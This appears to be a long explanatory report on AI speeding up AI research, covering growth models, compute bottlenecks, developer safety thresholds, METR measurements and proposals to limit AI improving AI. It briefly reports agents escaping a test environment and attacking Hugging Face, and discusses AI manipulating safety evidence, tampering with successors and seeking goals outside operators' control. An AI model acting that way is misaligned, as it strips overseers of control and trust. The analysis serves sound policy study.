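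AI doesn't yet do all the research, so their calibration also needs an estimate of how much each gain in ability adds to research effort. They estimate from Epoch's data that a one-point rise on the capabilities index takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. With *L* ÷ *b* equal to 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point also makes research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has actually made research about 9% more productive since the launch of coding agents. On these numbers, AI helps researchers substantially, but progress still depends on adding more people and computing power.

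That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of this rate, and the requirement varies widely with the estimate used in the formula. For every estimate, the table assumes that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *L* ÷ *b* | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
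| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 14% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the current 9% would already be enough. The 3.5-fold estimate contradicts the tenfold one, because both cover all of model development. The 2.5-fold and 3-fold estimates don't simply contradict it, because they cover only the initial training of models. The 9% is no more certain than the tenfold estimate, because it relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

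Acceleration can also end. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use one unit of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1, and further work on it can save only the last 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures.

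A year of fast progress therefore doesn't show whether gains are compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* explains this with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next development cycle, and below 1 the effect dies away. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is below 1. Anthropic's doubling is consistent with a number above or below 1.

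### The argument over compute

AI agents can increase research labour much more easily than they can increase the number of chips available for experiments. Whether this imbalance matters depends on how well labour can substitute for computing. Suppose labour and chips matter equally to an AI company's research, and the company then gets ten times as much labour but no more chips.

| Relationship between labour and compute | Research output |
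|---|---|
| Each experiment needs a fixed amount of both | No change |
| Equal shares, as in Cotra's estimate | 3.2 times as much |
| Either can fully replace the other | 5.5 times as much |

People who expect a bottleneck can point to the amount of computing that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. An agent may think of a hundred new training methods in an afternoon, but testing them still requires chips. If a method works only in very large models, a small-scale test won't show that it works.

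METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic. Tom Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the doubling rules out the strict view in the table's first row, because progress sped up when labour grew faster than before and compute did not. He still considers it plausible that compute will become a constraint later, and thinks an intelligence explosion "could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

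Davidson's argument depends on compute having grown no faster than before, and the public evidence for this is incomplete. METR's public statement covers training compute, but the dispute is about compute for experiments. Some research compute has clearly grown quickly, at least at OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. If Anthropic also bought many more chips for experiments, its doubling is weaker evidence about whether labour can replace them. METR's analysis of bottlenecks might settle this, but Anthropic redacted it.

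Before co-writing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour substitutes for compute from changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. It would be cheaper for a company to ask its managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until a company publishes such results, the strict bottleneck view looks doubtful and the milder one remains open.

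### What reaches other fields

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that produce value in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the narrow ones, so AI could get rapidly better at improving AI without getting better at other work at the same pace. Faster AI research may still make models better at medicine, law and everything else, which is why people sometimes conclude that coding and research skills amplify every other capability.

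They consider a clean split between the two a simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably cover most tasks with answers that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and some of the gains might spread further. Progress would be slower where good data are scarce or where checking an answer takes months. A model can find out in seconds whether its program runs, but testing whether a new drug prevents strokes over five years takes at least five years.

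Amdahl's law applies to these fields too. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and two of those years are spent on desk work that AI can do ten times faster. Development then takes 8.2 years, which is only about 1.2 times faster. Better models could speed up development more if they also changed which experiments people run, since a model that identified early which drugs would fail could save years of trials. But the model would need trial results to learn to identify those drugs correctly.

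Slow adoption further delays the gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives may not notice everything their staff do with AI, but these numbers are far below a doubling. AI therefore does seem to amplify work in other fields, but unevenly, and the speed of AI research is a poor predictor of how much it amplifies any one of them.

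AI systems can also speed up AI research by doing useful work in other fields. When a model helps a hospital or a payroll office, its developer earns money and spends some of it on chips for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback loop can contribute to acceleration even if AI systems do no AI research. A system that stayed within its declared domain could therefore still help pay for a more capable successor.

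Faster AI research would do little at first for the company with the payroll agent, because its accountant would still have to check the results, the tax authority would still set the rules, and people would still get paid once a month. But if models improved twice as fast, the model inside the agent would change as much in six months as it used to in a year, and the company would have to test twice as often what the agent can do outside payroll.

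## How do safety frameworks define AI research thresholds?

Most leading AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. Several of these frameworks include a threshold for AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The threshold describes how much AI contributes to AI progress, so it does not provide a ready-made boundary for a declared domain, which would have to specify the tasks a system may do. A developer that crosses the threshold can usually keep using AI for research.

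### The parts of a threshold

*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2024 announcement, defines a capability threshold as an ability that would require stronger safeguards than the developer's current ones. To use a threshold, the developer needs a definition of the ability, a test for it and a safeguard to apply if a model has it.

Biological weapons are a fairly clear case. Anthropic's definition covers models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Testers can measure how much a model helps people with the difficult steps. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection for the model's weights, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

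Developers can normally go ahead with a model that crosses a threshold if they meet certain conditions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, for example, the company could deploy such a model once it had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need further ones.

### Why AI research is on the list

Safety frameworks list AI R&D alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks because it could bring the other dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them, even though a faster training run doesn't itself hurt anyone. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers that put the possible speed-up at two to twenty times. If progress became ten times faster, a government that needs a year to prepare for the next generation of models would have about five weeks.

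Anthropic gives much the same reason. Its category is "automated R&D in key domains", with energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. For now, it tests only AI R&D, partly because current systems are good at it and partly because it is easier to assess. Anthropic bases the rule on acceleration, one of the ways a skill can be general, arguing that AI R&D alone could speed up AI progress so much that the threats from all the other fields develop very quickly.

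OpenAI's risk framework lists AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability is included only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Of these criteria, self-improvement meets measurability least well, as attempts to measure it show.

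### What the definitions measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains two tests, and meeting either is enough. The replacement test is whether Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The acceleration test has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
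2. Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

To illustrate the doubling, Anthropic describes a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, two such years of progress happen in one, so the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic also warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

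Anthropic has changed its AI research threshold several times. In 2025 it had two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect, replacing that threshold with one for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

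Awkwardly, the lower threshold disappeared just as Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models had reached it. Version 3.0 kept much of the duty that came with it, because a separate threshold requires Anthropic to report on the risk from AI systems with enough access and ability to sabotage important work. The July wording also bases the acceleration test on what is happening, or about to happen, at the company, whereas the February threshold was based on what a model could do.

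OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for Californian and European rules and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

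The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning R&D. One is reached when developers' use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other is reached when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework bases its recommended protection for model weights on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 on that scale should stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and level 4 should stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

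| Framework and level | What is measured | Level that triggers safeguards | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Staff replaced | All research scientists and engineers, at a competitive cost | Security research, logs of AI development, alignment assessments, reviewed risk reports |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Rate of AI progress | Double, plausibly because of automation | The same |
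| OpenAI, High | Help given to researchers | A strong mid-career engineer for each researcher | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Research ability or rate of progress | A superhuman research scientist, or a model generation in a fifth of the time | Safeguards during development, before any release |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate of AI progress | Substantially above historical rates | Security at about RAND level 3 |
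| Google DeepMind, automation | Staff replaced | Any Google team working to improve AI | Security at about RAND level 4 |

The levels are far apart. A lasting doubling of the pace of progress could meet Anthropic's acceleration test but would fall well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level is based on how much AI helps researchers, who can become much more productive before progress doubles. Cotra estimates that they would have to do at least four times as much work to double progress.

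Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for AI R&D.

### Effects and subjects

These definitions are based on researchers replaced, help given or time saved, rather than on a subject area such as "maintaining payroll software". An agent that only repairs the software that feeds data into training could contribute a good deal to a doubling if slow data was the bottleneck, even though it may never touch a network design. Another agent might design many new architectures and contribute nothing because none of them works.

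The payroll agent trains a classifier at step 3 and its own model at step 5. Both steps are machine learning, but the agent replaces no AI researchers and doesn't change how fast anyone's models improve, so it is far below every threshold in the table. If an AI laboratory used the same underlying model for its research, that use could contribute to crossing a threshold.

Acceleration thresholds are hard to use as domain boundaries because they depend on the combined effect of thousands of tasks over months. A boundary has to separate allowed tasks from prohibited ones, preferably before an agent starts them. No single bug fix doubles the rate of progress, so a supervisor reviewing a request for a faster data loader can't tell from Anthropic's definition whether to allow it.

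An operator could still use the thresholds to decide when to re-examine a domain. If a developer announces that its models can replace a team of researchers, a company that lets one of those models edit its own scaffold has good reason to check what the model now does there.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage comes closer to what a domain boundary requires. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act independently and deceive. An operator can grant or withhold that access for each system. Anthropic heads its list "capability or usage threshold", acknowledging that some of the danger depends on where people deploy a model. But even this threshold doesn't depend on whether the work is coding, research or accounting.

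### Testing for acceleration

Measuring an unreleased model's effect on a year of research would take a year, so developers have relied on proxies, mostly software tasks that a program can grade. Anthropic's 2023 policy set an early checkpoint using tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Such tasks are easy to repeat and their results are hard to dispute, but they leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

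A low score may also reflect a poor test. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

As models began to complete the software tasks, developers lost the easiest way to show that a threshold was still distant. Anthropic now also measures how its staff use AI. Its R&D Automation Index rates work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person oversees it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that no area had reached full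 autonomy.

The index is closer to real research than a set of test problems, but it measures who does the work, while the acceleration test concerns how fast results arrive. Even if AI led three-quarters of the tasks, the remaining quarter could limit the overall speed, as Amdahl's law implies. Anthropic also acknowledges a risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The essay also objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist, even though models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks. Both complaints seem fair, because a company with a lot of money at stake shouldn't be the only judge of whether its models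 meet a standard as vague as "superhuman".

### METR's time horizon

The best-known software proxy is the time horizon from METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic's acceleration. It is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes the tasks as software engineering and related research, and reports that the best horizon at 50% reliability grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

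METR times people on the tasks, runs the model on the same ones, and fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* describes how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Those two points make *k* about 0.58. The curve then implies that success declines gradually beyond five hours, to about 43% on eight-hour tasks and 28% on 24-hour tasks. It also implies that 95% reliability would require keeping to tasks of about two minutes. Someone deciding whether AI can replace a research engineer would get very different impressions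 from the two ends of the curve.

The estimate rested on only a few long tasks. The Decoder reports 14 samples, and METR thought the upper limit of its range, more than 20 hours, was probably noise. The estimate also depends on the method. METR's revised table, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), put the same model at 5 hours 20 minutes, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

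Newer models have made the problem worse. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, but the strongest models complete most of METR's tasks. If a test contained only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky success would change the score on them by 20 percentage points. In May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. A developer that had tied its safeguards to a 40-hour horizon, for example, would now be unable to tell whether its model had reached that level.

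Better tasks would solve only part of this problem. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell in the middle of Anthropic's old two-to-eight-hour range, but Anthropic judged that even its successor, Opus 4.6, couldn't fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. Agents have also done all the engineering for unpublished papers without making real progress on the research question. A long time horizon on well-specified tasks is evidence that automated research is getting closer, but it doesn't show whether the pace of progress has doubled.

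### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's definition was tested on its own models in November 2026. Its August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR then examined the unredacted report and, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. That is hardly far enough below two to base a safety decision on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

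The evidence from October left it unclear whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and a threshold of two lies well inside it. Cotra, whose comment Mowshowitz quotes, read the same evidence and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

In an investor document filed with the US financial regulator on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 stating that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the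 other is about where the company's research is heading.

Allowing forecasts makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for a clear trend would strengthen its safeguards late. If a new model appeared every two months and the trend took three models to show, the faster research would have been going on for half a year before the company noticed. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it has previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards.

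But a forecast is harder to check. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept out of its report, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects. Outsiders can see that Anthropic chose the cautious answer, but if it had chosen the other one, they couldn't have shown that it was wrong.

### The EU Code of Practice

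European law addresses automated AI R&D less directly. The AI Act's preamble mentions models that train other models among the possible risks of general-purpose AI. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

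Automated AI R&D isn't one of the four risks. The code mentions self-improvement, and AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI, as possible sources of a loss of control. It also lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities developers should consider when they look for further risks. A developer can therefore treat automated research as a cause of another risk without stating how much automation would be too much.

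The code requires developers to define their own risk levels and to develop or use a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. On paper, that goes further than a duty to improve security, since a developer that couldn't judge the risks acceptable would have to stop or restrict the work. But the developer sets the levels and makes the first judgment, so the requirement's effect depends heavily on the company's framework.

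Compliance frameworks can be weaker than the voluntary policies beside them. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Such a gap would be modest for a chatbot but is large for AI R&D, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

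### What a developer must do after crossing

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop or limit automated AI research. The company plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for trouble from people or AI systems. It also plans to get better at finding ways around its own filters, to assess its models' alignment, partly by examining their internal workings, and to publish reports that an outsider reviews.

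Anthropic finished some of this work before the November announcement. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed its goal for testing the filters that guard against biological weapons, after comparing an automated system with the outside testers it pays to find weaknesses. This work is useful, but it means a developer can complete one of the safeguards for automated AI research without changing how it does AI research.

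Developers set thresholds for AI R&D because progress might become too fast for everyone else. Critics make a strong point that the main safeguards, security and monitoring, do little to slow it. A laboratory could apply both perfectly and still double its pace of research repeatedly. Better security does address a real danger, since someone who stole the model could use it to speed up their own research, and monitoring may catch an agent that tampers with its successor.

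Anthropic's reason for not promising more is competition. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and a careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following on its own. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a strong case that even hostile states and its own chief executive couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic has made some commitments that depend on competitors doing the same, and it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

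The argument about competition is reasonable, but every leading developer can make it, and a threshold that no developer will act on alone can't restrain any of them. Anthropic also raises a practical difficulty with the stricter recommendations, which is that AI systems might be able to manipulate the evidence in a safety case once they do much of the research behind it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August already includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude.

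OpenAI's Critical level is the main exception to the criticism because it limits development itself. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards while developing a model at this level, whether or not it plans a release, and its framework calls for a halt to further development until it has specified what adequate means. But according to the essay on OpenAI's red line, the framework never defines the safeguards, which leaves OpenAI to decide when the halt ends.

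OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold suggests how an AI research threshold might work in practice. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. By September, it had classified the model as Critical and begun releasing it with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. The threshold changed the conditions of the release and possibly its date, but did not prevent it.

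Anthropic has since gone further than its own framework requires. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that, after training a model that advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it to help develop later models, though it may use the model for safety work in the meantime. Unlike the safeguards in the policy, this rule restricts what people may use the model for. Someone therefore has to decide which tasks count as research on future models and which count as safety work, a problem the thresholds avoid. A faster training program, for example, could serve both purposes.

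## How do proposals to limit AI treat coding and AI research?

Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only that company's newest models. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed limits that would apply to everyone. Most of these proposals would not restrict fixing a payroll bug but would restrict at least some AI research. Some distinguish the two by the task, and others by what the AI system can do, what a training run is for, or how much people still take part, so the same code can be allowed under one proposal and forbidden under another.

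### Services that build services

A service-based restriction permits AI only as bounded services for stated tasks and forbids open-ended general agents. The idea of organising AI as services comes from Comprehensive AI Services, a model that the engineer Eric Drexler published in 2019. He offered it partly as a description of how AI was already developing and partly as a safer way to develop it. In his model, one service might translate documents and another might design circuits. Each service's objective includes limits on time, resources and scope, so a solution scores worse if it uses extra computing or causes effects outside the task. Together, the services provide general intelligence, though none of them has to be a general agent.

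New needs keep arising, so the collection has to include a service that develops new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. A development service could use other services to gather examples, propose network designs, run the training and test the result. If one of these services finds a better way to train networks, the developers can use it to rebuild the design and testing services too, so they do the next job better. AI keeps improving AI in this loop, but no system modifies itself or needs the goal of becoming more capable.

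Drexler considers automated R&D of this kind the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. His model therefore allows the activity that later proposals try to restrict. A law that only required AI to be provided as bounded services would also allow it, because "make this training program faster" is a bounded task.

In Drexler's model, control comes largely from people outside the loop. He distinguishes taking part in each step of the research from guiding it and from monitoring it, and he thinks basic research could go quickly without becoming less safe even if fewer people took part. He is more cautious about automating the development of systems that act in the world. People who monitor from outside need a measure that the loop isn't optimising, because the loop's own score can become misleading, as it did in Amazon's experiment with training recipes.

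Drexler revisited his model of AI services after GPT-4 appeared. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought his model still fitted, since developers were using fine-tuning and instructions to adapt general models to focused roles. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that a language model could play the part of an AI with plans for world conquest if someone prompted it to. The model behind a bounded service still has general abilities, so confining a modern coding service to its task limits only what the model is permitted to do.

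### Whether a single task can stay single

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that a narrow task guarantees a narrow system. They explain why in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Senior people in AI had suggested to them that a very persuasive AI could convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. It would only have to talk, so nobody would need to give it robots or a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in four steps:

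1. To persuade people who distrust it, the AI must predict their reactions to many possible statements and find the few that lead to the intended result.
2. Predicting people that well requires machinery general enough to think at least the thoughts that people can think.
3. Developers grow an AI through training and don't design its parts, so they can't make this machinery work only on predicting people.
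4. An AI with such machinery could also work out that it would achieve its own goals more easily outside its operators' control.

The argument doesn't apply to every coding job. Correcting a tax rule requires nothing like superhuman persuasion, and the argument's second step fails if learned routines are enough for the task. The argument fits original AI research better, because a researcher has to reason about untried training methods. Yudkowsky and Soares put AI systems that can do alignment research in the same class as the super-persuader.

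They also consider a much tighter limit: an AI that outputs only mathematical proofs, which a trusted program then checks. They accept that this might confine the AI, but ask what it could prove that would stop the next developer from building something dangerous. It couldn't prove "I am safe to use", because that isn't a mathematical statement. They think people who propose narrow AI tend to picture it as confined when discussing its dangers but almost unconfined when discussing its benefits.

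Drexler had already partly answered this kind of objection. A good translation system needs to know about contracts, recipes and funerals, but it only produces the same text in another language. General ability can serve a focused role, and he thinks it makes specialisation easier. This fairly describes the way many people use language models, and it shows that broad knowledge alone doesn't make a system act outside its task.

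But translation is a favourable example because its output is text for someone to read, whereas a coding agent writes programs that may act on other systems before anyone has looked at them. The two sides also have different abilities in mind. Drexler's examples are systems that perform well within a role, while Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a system capable enough to defeat whatever keeps it in its role. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026, so a developer can't assume that assigning a role is enough to contain an agent. But that happened in an evaluation of hacking skills, so it is weaker evidence about an agent that repairs payroll software.

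### Tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes to prevent artificial general intelligence and superintelligence while developing other kinds of AI, which he calls Tool AI. His test is whether a system combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence (meaning capability), the combination he considers dangerous.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter in the online edition of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, gives a bot that bids in auctions as an example of a system that is only autonomous, a small language model as one that is only general, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as one that is only highly capable. Systems that combine two of these properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would allow them, with considerable effort put into managing them.

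A current coding agent probably belongs close to the forbidden centre. It has some autonomy, since it works through long tasks by itself, and it programs better than many people do. Its generality depends partly on which tools the operator gives it, since coding agents with a browser and a file viewer have worked on research questions and done office work. An operator can move the same agent away from the centre by replacing its command line with a fixed menu, which reduces generality, or by requiring approval for each change, which reduces autonomy. The test is therefore easier to apply to a particular deployment than to a model. It also needs cut-off points, because all three properties come in degrees.

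Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions and wants guarantees that limit whatever the AI does by itself. He uses "guarantee" to mean a probability for some event, with a reason to believe the number. Suppose a developer could show that each change by the payroll agent had at most a one-in-a-million chance of affecting files outside payroll. If the agent made 10,000 changes in a year, the chance of at least one such accident would be at most about 1%. Nobody can yet support a figure like that for an agent built on a language model.

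Aguirre hopes that formal verification will eventually provide the reason. An engineer states a property precisely, such as "a person can always shut this program down", and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program has it. People can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre expects AI to help extend it to longer programs. He also wants governments to fund AI tools that rewrite existing software in a form that people can verify as secure. Tool AI would therefore include very capable coding systems, as long as a proof checker or a person had to approve their output before it was used.

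Proving many small properties of ordinary programs partly answers the challenge from *If Anyone Builds It* about which statement to prove. Such proofs would make the programs harder to attack without anyone having to prove that an AI is safe in general. However, they cover only the properties someone has stated formally. A checker could confirm that a payroll program never pays less than a given minimum, but it couldn't confirm that the program applies the law on apprentices correctly unless someone had first formalized that law.

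Aguirre argues that physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist because physicists already exist and better tools would help them. The same reasoning suggests he would let AI researchers use a tool that speeds up their experiments but not an agent that runs the research programme. In March 2025, he was confident that people could manage Tool AI, provided the tools stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of that time. Coding agents have become much more capable since then.

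### No AIs improving AIs

*A Narrow Path* (2024) is a plan to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It restricts coding more directly than Tool AI does. Its condition of "no AIs improving AIs" bars any AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". The plan exempts minor help, such as an AI writing trivial functions or GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, correcting typing errors. A language model that trained itself by optimising its own parameters would break the rule.

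The condition is meant to keep any feedback between AI systems slow enough for people to understand and supervise, and to stop anyone from using AI to evade the plan's other limits. Those limits concern AI that can break out of its environment, AI without known bounds, and AI that is superhuman at general tasks.

starship006 (2024), a pseudonymous critic, finds the other conditions more reasonable but expects the line between major and minor help to be either too strict to implement or too weak to matter. One example is a short program for hyperparameter search, which tries out training settings. A programmer could reasonably call that a trivial function, yet its whole purpose is to find a better model. Speed raises a similar problem. If an assistant drafts in a minute what an engineer would have written in an hour, each function may be trivial while the total time saved is large.

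In the same critique, starship006 predicts that AI companies would push hard against the rule because it hinders their main work. starship006 holds the view only "semi-weakly" and would prefer a less burdensome plan centred on control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would work even if a model tried to get round them.

One of the plan's authors replied online that its detailed policy had narrowed the rule by defining "found systems", which are AI systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. An ordinary compiler or a hand-written search program isn't a found system, so the rule allows its use in improving AI. Another reader pointed out that optimisation also produces the weights of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today, so the rule would still be onerous.

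The definition excludes ordinary software from the rule but leaves unclear how much help from a language model counts as major. Oddly, an engineer is allowed to write a hyperparameter search program by hand, but if a language model writes an identical program, somebody has to decide whether the model played a major role.

In 2024, correcting typing errors was a recognisable description of a coding assistant's work. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code and leads about a quarter of its AI research work. Enforcing the rule today would mean undoing much of how Anthropic operates, so it would be far more disruptive than in 2024. Claude's larger role also makes the tightening feedback loop described in the plan less speculative.

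### A monopoly on one kind of training

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which the research group presents as work in progress, would restrict much less. Many proposals for an international AI project would put all frontier development under its control. Forethought would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that meet two conditions:

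1. The run uses more than a set amount of training compute.
2. It aims to produce AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research, machine-learning engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

A company could still train a very large model for cancer screening, and anyone could train a small model for any purpose. Forethought singles out AI R&D for much the same reason as the safety frameworks do, which is that it could speed up progress. It adds that a small lead over rivals could then become decisive.

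The proposal comes in two versions. In one, companies need permission for any run above the compute limit, which they get by accepting oversight and agreeing not to improve the automation of AI R&D. In the other, they need no permission, but it is illegal to make an AI system above the limit that meaningfully improves that automation. Forethought describes the first as more restrictive and the second as riskier.

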